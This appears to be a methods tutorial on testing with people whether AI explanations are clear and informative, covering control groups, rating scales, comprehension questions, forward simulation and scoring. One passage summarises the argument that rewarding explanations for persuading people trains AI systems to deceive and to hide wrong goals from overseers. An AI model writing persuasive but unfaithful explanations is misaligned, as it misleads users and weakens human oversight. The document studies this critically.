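# How to test on people whether AI explanations are clear and informative

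## What such a test is for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An explanation might be a highlighted image, a list of reasons or a paragraph of text that accounts for a system's output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. Researchers can run experiments to test whether people do understand it.

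In a scenario from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Cora, who is 57, asks for $14,318 over 36 months. The bank refuses and explains that it would have refused even a loan of $1,397, because she is 57. A test of this explanation should show whether Cora understands it and whether she has learned something true about the model that lets her predict how it would treat a younger applicant, or her own request for a shorter loan. The study instead asked participants to compare the explanation with and without the clause about age and pick the version more useful to the customer. Their preference is useful to know, but a person could prefer the longer version and still wrongly conclude that the bank refuses everyone over 50.

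### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. For an image, this is usually a heatmap with the most influential regions in the warmest colours. A rule states a condition under which the system gives a certain output, for example "refuse if the amount exceeds $10,000 and the term exceeds two years". A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, such as requesting a smaller loan, which the bank would have approved. (Cora's reason is a semi-factual, which describes a change that would have made no difference.) A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary prose, like the chatbot's answer in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) when a retiree named Jane asks why the bank denied her a loan for home renovation. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language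 model writes before its answer, and readers often take it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

An explanation can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the reason for a particular loan refusal as an example of a local explanation. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered a loan refusal under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They preferred local explanations and found them clearer and more intuitive than global ones.

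### Clearness, informativeness and faithfulness

Clarity is how easily and correctly people understand an explanation. Informativeness is how much the explanation improves what people can correctly predict or judge about the AI system. Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what caused the output.

Clearness and informativeness depend on the reader. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), another loan study, six participants described counterfactual explanations as helpful and easy to read, but overall, the people who saw counterfactuals understood their explanations less well than those who saw feature-based ones. Faithfulness does not depend on the reader, because it is a relation between the explanation and the system.

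An explanation can have some of the three properties and lack others. "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria" is clear but uninformative. Cora can repeat it word for word but can't predict anything with it. The model's full equation, with a weight for every item on the form, is informative but hard to understand. A loan officer with a calculator could work out every decision from it, but most applicants would give up. "We refused you because of your age" is clear but false if the model reacted to the size of the loan. Cora would understand it and leave with a wrong belief about the bank. She might still predict some later decisions correctly if older applicants happen to ask for larger loans, so a test can expose the false reason only with cases in which age and loan size lead to different predictions.

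Readers' ratings do not reliably separate whether an explanation is clear, informative or correct. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, distinguish explanations that are clear or ambiguous, instructive or "tautological and placebic", and correct or wrong. (A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the system.) They asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to read 20 electrocardiograms with the help of a simulated AI system. A cardiologist had written the explanations, and eight of the 20 were wrong or not entirely pertinent. The doctors rated each explanation for comprehensibility, utility and "appropriateness", which combined pertinence and correctness. The three ratings were strongly correlated (.80 to .86), and correct explanations were rated only slightly higher than faulty ones, which was not a statistically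 significant difference. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a real difference. The result still counts against relying on ratings, because these were trained readers judging matters in their own field.

A faithful explanation can mislead too. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of health predictions made by two models. The models were simple enough to inspect directly, so every explanation was faithful by construction. One explanation was a bar chart of how much each measurement mattered to the model. Participants then judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer. A typical trap was the statement that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. This is impossible to infer from the chart, which shows how much each measurement matters but not whether it raises or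 lowers the risk. People best understood the bar chart and a picture of how the prediction changes with two of the measurements. They also over-read these two explanations the most, and those who did tended to be overconfident. Both explanations would have scored well on a test of comprehension alone.

### Informing and convincing

An explanation can also convince readers without reflecting what the model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to humans, and point out that an explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a system with a separate component, trained on reasons written by people, that writes reasons for the model's decisions. Its output will be plausible because it resembles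 human reasons, but nothing in the training ties it to what the model did. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) write that the goal of explainability should be "to inform human users, never to appease or ...". Their research agenda asks how technical work on AI could lower the risk of human extinction, and transparency and explainability is the first of its 29 research directions. They argue that rewarding a system whenever its explanation persuades a person that the output was right does little harm if the output is right, but otherwise rewards whatever text best hides the mistake. Developers would then in effect be training the system to deceive. Critch and Krueger fear that such systems would make it harder to notice that a powerful AI system has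 the wrong goals before someone deploys it.

If a study measures how many people agree with the system after reading its explanation, a persuasive falsehood will score well. It is better to measure how many people reach the correct answer, including in cases where the system was wrong. Critch and Krueger want researchers to find out both which features of explanations people instinctively prefer and which features improve human judgment, which may not be the same.

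### What a control group does

Suppose 100 people read Cora's refusal and the reason for it, then predict what the model will decide about a new applicant, a task researchers call forward simulation. Seventy get it right. This does not by itself show that the reason helped, because people already have ideas about how banks behave, and perhaps 68 would have got it right without the reason. The test therefore needs a control group, which does the same task on the same cases but sees no explanation or a different one.

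The experimenter also has to assign participants to groups at random. If participants chose for themselves, the more careful ones might be more likely to open the explanation, and the effect of their carefulness would be mistaken for an effect of the text. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, though not identical, in arithmetic skill, patience, experience with loans and everything else that nobody thought to measure.

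Each participant *i* has two possible scores, *Y*ᵢ(1) with the explanation and *Y*ᵢ(0) without it, but the experimenter sees only one of them. If participants are assigned to groups at random, the difference between the two groups' mean scores is an unbiased estimate of the explanation's average effect, which is the average of *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0). In the example, this estimate would be two percentage points, and with groups of 100, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

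*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes an experiment of this type with an image classifier, a system that assigns pictures to categories. Participants studied five pictures along with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without seeing any explanations. They did this three times. During the study phase, one group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw a non-informative explanation. The experimenters chose the pictures so that the classifier was right half the time. A participant who learned nothing about the classifier and just named the object in each picture would therefore score 50%, and scoring reliably higher required knowing something about how the classifier behaves.

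Strictly, a control group is a comparison group, and its members need not check anything. The phrase "human control group" can cause confusion because people also use it loosely for a panel that checks a system's explanations, with "control" meaning human oversight. The experts who compared explanations of a loan refusal in *The explanation dialogues* did that kind of checking. Such a panel can catch obvious faults, but it cannot show what difference an explanation makes, because there is nobody to compare the panel with.

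Comparing randomly assigned groups shows only the effect of what was done differently between them. Cabitza and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to two groups. One group made a diagnosis before seeing the AI system's advice, and the other saw the advice first. Both groups then read the explanations. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the order, but not how doctors would have done without explanations.

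### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and how realistic the task is.

The top level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. Loan officers would review actual applications with and without the explanations, and researchers would count the errors the officers caught. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same task.

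Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. For example, members of the public might predict the model's decisions on invented applicants. Participants are cheaper and easier to find, and the experimenter can control the difficulty, so this level suits general questions such as which form of explanation people understand best when they are short of time. Its weakness is that the test differs from the real setting, where the applicant has money at stake and the officer has other applicants waiting.

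Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a stand-in for quality, such as the number of conditions in a rule, or they alter the inputs that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation. It is also appropriate when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

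Some researchers would put more weight on this last level. Nauta and colleagues report the objection that user studies favour simple explanations that match what people expect over explanations closer to what the network does. The objection is sound for faithfulness, which a computed check on altered inputs tests better than a user study does. But no computation on the model can show that Cora understood her letter.

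### How rare tests on people are

Most published work on explainable AI doesn't seem to include tests on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 128, or 0.7%, included a test of their explanations on people. Suh had expected 30 or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

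For the count, a first search collected papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI" or a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". A second search kept only those that also had "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". That left 253 papers. Three people scored each one by hand, and the team set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported some experiment with people.

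Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so the figure is likely to be too low. The search terms include neither "user study" nor "participants", so the search could miss an abstract that announces "a user study with 60 participants", or any paper that mentions its experiment only in the main text. The unread papers also include some that use explanations to study a scientific problem and have little reason to test them on readers, though Suh and colleagues believe these are a small minority. They concede that the search could be wrong by a factor of ten, but reply that the share would still be only 7%.

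Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Only one in five included a user study, and one in three offered nothing beyond hand-picked examples. This count covers a narrower group of papers than the 0.7% figure, but it is based on reading them, so the 0.7% is best treated as a lower bound.

Not all of the 128 papers contained a good test. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Others asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare its explanations with rival ones full of grammatical or logical errors.

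### The steps of a test

1. State what readers should understand, and what they should be able to predict or judge, after seeing the explanation.
2. Choose separate measures for clearness and informativeness.
3. Decide what the control group will see.
4. Choose participants who resemble the intended readers, and cases that include some of the system's mistakes.
5. Fix the number of participants, the analysis and the pass mark before collecting any answers.
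6. Assign participants to groups at random and run the test.
7. Compare the groups, and check separately whether the explanation led people to accept wrong outputs.
8. Judge the result against the pass mark.

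## Measuring whether an explanation is clear

Ratings and response times mostly measure how quickly and easily people understand an explanation, while comprehension questions and restatements measure how accurately they understand it. Ratings are the weakest evidence and restatements the strongest, but restatements take the most work to collect and score.

To collect a rating, the experimenter shows participants a statement such as "The letter was easy to understand" and offers seven answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A good statement covers only one property. "The letter was clear and useful" covers two, so a reader who found the letter clear but useless has no good answer. Even a good statement measures only the reader's impression, and someone who misread Cora's letter may have found it very easy to understand.

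### Time to answer

Response time is the number of seconds between a question appearing and the participant submitting an answer. The question should have one right answer that people can find only by using the explanation. Otherwise, participants who don't read the explanation will answer fastest. For the same reason, experimenters should report accuracy alongside time.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used response times to study how the length and structure of an explanation affect its readers. The researchers told online workers that a machine learning system had learned which meals, or in a parallel version which medicines, suited various aliens. They chose aliens because nobody has prior knowledge of what aliens eat. The explanation was a set of rules, one of which recommended dairy or vegetables if the weather was rainy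 and the alien grumpy, or if the alien was calm. Participants had to choose a suitable meal, check a suggested one, or work out whether changing the circumstances would change the answer. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary the number of lines, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same condition recurred.

Participants took about six seconds longer to answer correctly for each new concept and about one second longer for each extra line, though the effect of lines was statistically significant in only one of the two versions. Repeating conditions made no significant difference. Participants were also about 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. This is surprising, since writers often define terms to make a text easier. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions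 made the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why any difficulty showed up in response times rather than accuracy. If they had recorded only accuracy, they might have concluded that ten lines of rules are as clear as two.

Only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Many who failed were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too hard, and a test of clarity should include such people.

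*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, concludes that a moderate level of detail can help people understand an AI system, so the shortest explanation may not always be the clearest. It also cites evidence that people benefit from seeing a simplified explanation first and the details later.

Response times can be similar even when understanding differs widely. In Xuan and colleagues' study of health predictions, participants spent between 2.9 and 3.2 minutes on each of four kinds of explanation, but the share who correctly judged a statement about what the explanation contained ranged from 50% to 85%.

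### Comprehension questions

A comprehension question tests whether readers know what is in the explanation. Cora's letter told her that the bank would have refused even $1,397, because she is 57. After reading it, participants could mark each of these statements "true", "false" or "cannot tell from the letter":

1. If Cora had asked for $1,397, the bank would have lent it to her. (False.)
2. The bank gave Cora's age as the reason why asking for less would not have helped. (True.)
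3. The bank refuses everyone over 50. (Cannot tell. The letter covers only one applicant.)

Statements should not copy whole phrases from the letter, or participants can answer by matching words. It also helps to try the questions on a few people who haven't seen the letter. If most of them get a question right, people can probably answer it from what they already believe about banks. With three possible answers, someone who guesses at random will get a third of the questions right on average, so a score of 40% is poor.

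The third statement tests whether people read too much into the letter. Xuan and colleagues built their study around this kind of statement. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that the explanation showed to be true or false and one that it left open. The first was randomly made true for some participants and false for others, so nobody could do well by always choosing "true".

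When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants were right using a picture of how the prediction changes with two measurements, 68% using a bar chart of importance, 53% using a counterfactual, and 50% using the model itself, shown as a diagram or an equation. When the explanation didn't give enough information, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% were right. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to four of each person's eight questions, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. People who did well on the first kind of statement were not significantly better at the second, so an experimenter needs to test both.

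Comprehension questions cover only the misunderstandings the experimenter thought of. They also give hints. A reader who missed the point about smaller loans may work it out from the $1,397 in the first statement.

### Restating the explanation

Asking people to restate the explanation in their own words avoids such hints. A good prompt specifies what to cover without giving away the answer, such as "A friend asks why the bank refused Cora and whether she should have asked for less. What do you tell them?" The experimenter should take the letter off the screen first, or some people will copy it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked participants to describe in 50 to 100 words how a model made its predictions, and gave them three guiding questions.

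Two people, called coders, then score every restatement independently, without knowing which group it came from. For Cora's letter they might count a restatement as correct if it mentions that the bank would have refused the smaller loan too, gives her age as the reason and adds nothing unsupported, such as an age limit. Suppose they score 50 restatements:

| | Coder B: correct | Coder B: incorrect | Total |
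|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: correct | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Coder A: incorrect | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 50 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. But two coders who each marked most answers "correct" without reading them would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance. Coder A marked 34/50 = 0.68 of the answers correct and coder B marked 32/50 = 0.64. By chance, both would mark an answer correct with probability 0.68 × 0.64 = 0.435, and both would mark it incorrect with probability 0.32 × 0.36 = 0.115. So *p*ₑ = 0.55 and

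κ = (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.56, the coders should discuss their ten disagreements, make the scoring rules more precise and score a new batch.

Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. Suppose two coders mark 50 answers as correct or incorrect. Both mark 44 correct and one incorrect, and they disagree on the other five, with one coder marking three of these correct and the other coder marking the remaining two correct. They agree on 90% of the answers, but kappa is only about 0.23, because both mark almost every answer correct and would agree on about 87% by chance. Researchers should therefore publish the table of how often each pair of marks occurred, as well as kappa.

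Restatements partly measure how well people write. A participant who understood the letter but is answering in a second language or in a hurry may leave out a point. Online participants can also have a chatbot write the answer. Chromik and colleagues excluded one person whose text had most likely come from a bot, and the temptation is greater now than in 2021.

Participants should restate the explanation before they answer comprehension questions, because the questions reveal part of the answer. They can rate the explanation first, but all groups should rate it at the same point, because ratings may change once people have had to use what they read.

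### Rating scales and the evidence behind them

Researchers often combine several ratings into a scale. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides one, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and defines satisfaction as "the degree to which users feel that they understand" the system. The scale's eight items cover whether the reader understands, whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for the reader's goals, and whether it helps the reader use the system, know how accurate it is and judge when to trust it. Only the first item is directly about clarity, so a clear explanation could score badly for lack of detail.

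Validating a scale means gathering evidence that it measures what it is meant to. Hoffman and colleagues began with nine items and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary. They counted both "essential" and "useful" as support. On an index from −1 to 1, average support ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across groups of respondents, around the threshold of 0.50 that they cite. They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which is high and means that people's answers to different items were closely related. But a high alpha doesn't show what the items measure, because answers to the eight items could also be closely related if they all measured how much people liked the explanation.

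Hoffman and colleagues then checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at one of their institutes rated explanations of topics such as how cruise control works and how computers predict hurricanes. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good ones averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30. (Eight items with five answers each allow at most 40 points, so this trial must have used a different response format or version.) The difference was large but not statistically significant by the usual standard. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but eight raters and very bad explanations are weak evidence for that. They did not check whether people who gave higher ratings had understood more.

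The researchers dropped one of the nine original items, "contains irrelevant details", because respondents had found it confusing. It was the only item for which agreement counted against the explanation, so someone who ticks "agree" for every item without reading will now be scored as satisfied.

Other researchers have since changed the wording. The first item was originally "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) replaced it with an item about understanding the trained model, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used one about knowing how "the machine learner" works. A person can understand an explanation without understanding the model, so scores from these versions aren't comparable. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, "how it works" can also refer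 either to the mechanism or just to how to operate something. An applicant might agree that she knows how the bank's system works because she managed to fill in the form.

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, proposed the System Causability Scale to measure how far an explanation gives its user a causal understanding. They modelled it on a popular ten-item questionnaire about how easy a computer system is to use. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50, so scores range from 0.2 to 1. Some statements are about clarity, such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations." Others are about the software around the explanation, such as whether the user could change the level of detail on demand. Cora's letter would lose points on that item however well the bank wrote it, because a reader can't adjust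 the level of detail in a letter.

The original paper does not validate the scale. It only illustrates its use with one doctor's rating of 0.86 for a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the scale's designers aimed for brevity rather than absolute validity. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes an Italian version, for which a panel of experts dropped the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly and reworded three others. Expert review can improve the items, but it cannot show that readers who give higher ratings understand more.

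A short measure may work as well for clarity alone. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used two items, one of them "The explanations were easy to understand", and reports that people's answers to the two were consistent with each other.

Adding scales does not always add information. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared written explanations of how a system spots fake reviews with explanations that highlighted words. They rated six qualities, and the estimated correlation between satisfaction and understandability was about .99. The study attributes this overlap to a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every answer. The doctors in the study by Cabitza and colleagues showed a similar pattern.

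### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it. Participants first learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, or procedures, such as cooking pasta.

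Chromik and colleagues tested whether the same happens with AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw 16 loan requests. Each request came with a predicted risk of default, and coloured shading showed how much each detail of the application had raised or lowered that risk. After exploring these explanations, participants wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. One group of 107 people took part online, while another 40 took part on a video call with a moderator and skipped the first stage.

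| Average self-rating | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group gave a lower rating after seeing their results than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group ended up less sure of themselves than before they had seen any explanation. On average, the online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

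The experiment had no control group. Ratings might have risen at first just because people spent longer with the loans, and a score of three out of eight on a hard test is discouraging whether or not you had overestimated your understanding. Still, the researchers had told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and people who understood that much should probably have done better on the test. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only when a moderator was present, which is the most useful result for an experimenter. The online participants, who spent less time on every task, did not notice the gap in their understanding until they saw their results.

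Conversation, like a test, can show people that they understand less than they thought. In *Information That Matters* (2024), an interview study about algorithmic decisions, one participant said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." In contrast, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which explanations that showed a model's inner workings improved people's measured understanding but did not significantly change how well they thought they understood.

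### Irrelevant detail

Readers also give higher ratings to explanations that include content that explains nothing. Weisberg and colleagues showed this in 2008 with explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. The researchers added to some explanations an irrelevant remark that brain scans implicated circuits in the frontal lobe. Such remarks made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the neuroscience was added.

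*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study online with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike the original study, the replication found no significant evidence that the neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. The paper also reports ratings of a single finding from 887 students, collected over many years of lectures. These students rated the good explanation highest when it came without the neuroscience. Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found a mild effect on laypeople, so the original result seems to be real but small.

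A bigger worry is that ratings differed little between good and bad explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, the online participants gave good explanations 0.89 on average and mere restatements 0.20. Which of the 18 findings was being explained affected the ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did. If a study asks people to rate explanations of only one or two AI outputs, its results could therefore depend mostly on which outputs it used.

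In an experiment with 322 people, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015) found that participants judged longer explanations more satisfying. However, Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length did not fully account for the appeal of neuroscience. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing explained. If a bank compared Cora's letter with a version twice as long that mentioned a "proprietary risk engine", people might well prefer the longer one. Shymanski and colleagues found people equally satisfied with empty and real explanations of an AI system.

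### What ratings are good for

A rating takes a few seconds and needs no coders, so almost any test can include one. Ratings also give some information about clarity. Participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues rated the picture and the bar chart easiest to understand, and they also understood the contents of these explanations best. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, people rated rules as harder to use when using them took longer, though online workers might dislike slow tasks simply because they earn less per hour.

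Ratings are most useful while the explanation is still a draft. If several people find Cora's letter hard to follow, the experimenter can ask which sentence they had to read twice and rewrite it before paying for a full test. Xuan and colleagues tried their explanations and questions on 12 researchers, revised them, and then ran further trials with 15 people online.

Participants in an experiment are paid to read a bank's letter to the end, but the bank's customers are not. If participants pass the comprehension questions but say they disliked the letter, the bank should take the complaint seriously, because many of its customers may stop reading after the first line.

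## Measuring whether an explanation is informative

Someone could answer every comprehension question about Cora's letter correctly and still be unable to predict the bank's decision on the next applicant. The usual test of informativeness is forward simulation, in which researchers compare how well people predict the system's decisions with and without having seen the explanation. If the explanation is informative, those who have seen it should predict better.

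Asking people how predictable the system seems isn't enough. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduces a rating scale for this impression. The ratings were significantly related to participants' trust in the system, but not to how often they predicted its output correctly.

### Forward simulation step by step

A test of the bank's letters could go like this:

1. The experimenter runs a set of loan applications through the bank's model, records the decisions, and sets some applications aside for the test.
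2. The experimenter assigns participants to two groups at random.
3. Both groups study the same applications and the bank's decisions on them. One group also reads the bank's letter about each decision.
4. Both groups see new applications, without decisions or letters, and predict whether the bank approved or refused each one.
5. The experimenter counts how many predictions match the bank's decisions and compares the groups.

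The control group learns about the model too, because it sees real decisions. Even without letters, some of its members may notice that the bank refuses long loans. The difference between the groups therefore shows what the letters add to the examples. Repeating steps 3 and 4 with fresh applications shows how quickly each group learns.

Forward simulation differs from counterfactual simulation, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines as a task where people see one output with its explanation and predict the output for an altered version of the same case.

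### Predicting the system's answer

A participant's prediction is correct if it matches the system's answer, even when that answer is wrong. For example, if a classifier labels a husky in the snow "wolf", the correct prediction is "wolf".

Some studies use the name "forward simulation" for a different task. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw pictures in which a heatmap method had masked the less important regions, and they had to name the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with the study's own method. This task measures whether people can recognise an object from the parts that remain visible, so a participant could name every object without learning when the classifier makes mistakes.

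In *Tell me more, tell me more*, Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024) deliberately tested whether people could give the true answer. They asked 573 people to match Google Street View pictures to cities, with feedback from an AI system. Explanations helped people with less prior knowledge to learn the task. This is a good test of whether explanations can teach people a skill, but people who get better at recognising cities may be no better at predicting the system's errors.

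The score depends on whether participants' answers are compared with the correct answer or with the AI's answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured both in a pilot study with 33 people and pictures of birds. With the explanations the researchers had developed, participants picked the true species in 43.4% of trials and the classifier's answer in 51.5%.

### Label leakage

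Suppose the bank printed approvals on green paper and refusals on red, and participants could see the letters during the test. They would predict every decision correctly without learning anything about how the bank decides. This problem is called label leakage, because the explanation reveals the answer (the label) without showing how the system reached it.

Real explanations can leak the model's output almost as badly. LIME, a popular method, approximates a model's behaviour around one case with a simple weighted sum of features. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that its explanations include a predicted probability, which usually reveals the output. They list three earlier studies in which people made predictions about the same cases the explanations covered. Testing people on new cases, shown without explanations, removes the problem.

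But hiding the explanations means the test partly measures memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Experimenters can reduce this problem by letting participants look back at the study examples while they make predictions.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, measured how much memory matters by asking 340 people to predict a model's output on wines or mushrooms. Some participants saw rules in the form of a small decision tree, and others saw weights, which are numbers to multiply by each attribute. A third group saw a mixture of the two. Each participant made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some without, and saw the model's answer after each.

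| Accuracy | Explanation on screen | Explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Rules, wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

People who saw weights did about equally well whether or not the explanations were still visible. On wine, they beat the rules group once the explanations had disappeared (72.3% against 63.9%), but on mushrooms the rules group did better while the explanations were visible (78.7% against 65.6%). The better format therefore depends on the data and on whether people can still see the explanation. The study can't show whether either format beats examples alone, because everyone saw some kind of explanation.

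Keeping these explanations on screen was less of a problem than keeping Cora's letter there would be, because they were global. The same tree applied to every mushroom, so participants still had to work out what it implied for the one in front of them. An experimenter testing a global explanation can decide whether to keep it on screen based on how people will use it. For example, the test should show loan officers the rules if they will have them pinned up beside their screens at work, but hide them if they will only read them once during training.

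### Cases the system gets wrong

If a classifier is right on 90% of the test cases, a participant asked to predict its outputs can score 90% by naming the object correctly each time, without having learned anything about the classifier. A test should therefore include about as many wrong outputs as right ones, at least where participants know the subject well enough to recognise the true answer.

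*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) did not take this precaution. It used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, chosen so that every method was between 80% and 90% accurate. Participants could also see the explanation while predicting the output. They could do well by working out the right label themselves or by reading the model's answer in the explanation, so a high score would be weak evidence of what they had learned.

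Hase and Bansal balanced their cases more finely. In their movie review task, a model classified reviews as positive or negative. They included equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the model had classified half of each correctly. A participant who always answered "positive" would have scored only 50%, and so would one who always gave the review's true label.

Another precaution is to hide what the answers mean. In a preliminary study with 24 students, Bin Rawshan and colleagues called the two possible outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that nobody could use what they already knew about poisonous mushrooms. The same problem affects language models that stand in for participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) suggests that they may rely mainly on their prior knowledge of the task.

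A balanced set of cases makes the system look less reliable than it is. The scores are useful for comparing groups, but they don't show how often people would predict the system correctly in everyday use.

### Three ways to score the gain

Let *A*ₑ be the accuracy of the group that saw explanations and *A*꜀ the accuracy of the control group. The simplest score is the difference, *A*ₑ − *A*꜀. If the groups correctly predict 84.1% and 62.9% of the system's answers, the gain is 21.2 percentage points.

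The ratio *A*ₑ/*A*꜀ expresses the same gain relative to the control group's accuracy, here 84.1/62.9 ≈ 1.34. A ratio of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The highest possible ratio depends on the control group's accuracy. If the control group scores 90%, perfect predictions give a ratio of only 1.11. Comparing error rates instead gives a different ratio. In the first example, errors fell from 37.1% to 15.9%, a factor of 2.3. Anyone who reports a ratio should therefore also report both accuracies.

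Both scores miss changes in confidence. If participants state a probability for each possible answer, the experimenter can measure the gain in bits. Suppose the bank refused an application. A participant who would have given refusal a probability of 0.6 without the explanations gives it 0.8 with them. The gain is

log₂(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.42 bits.

Accuracy would not reflect this improvement, because the participant thinks refusal more likely in both cases. If the participant had become certain of refusal, the gain would have been log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 0.74 bits. If the explanation had lowered the participant's probability of refusal from 0.6 to 0.3, the loss would have been one bit.

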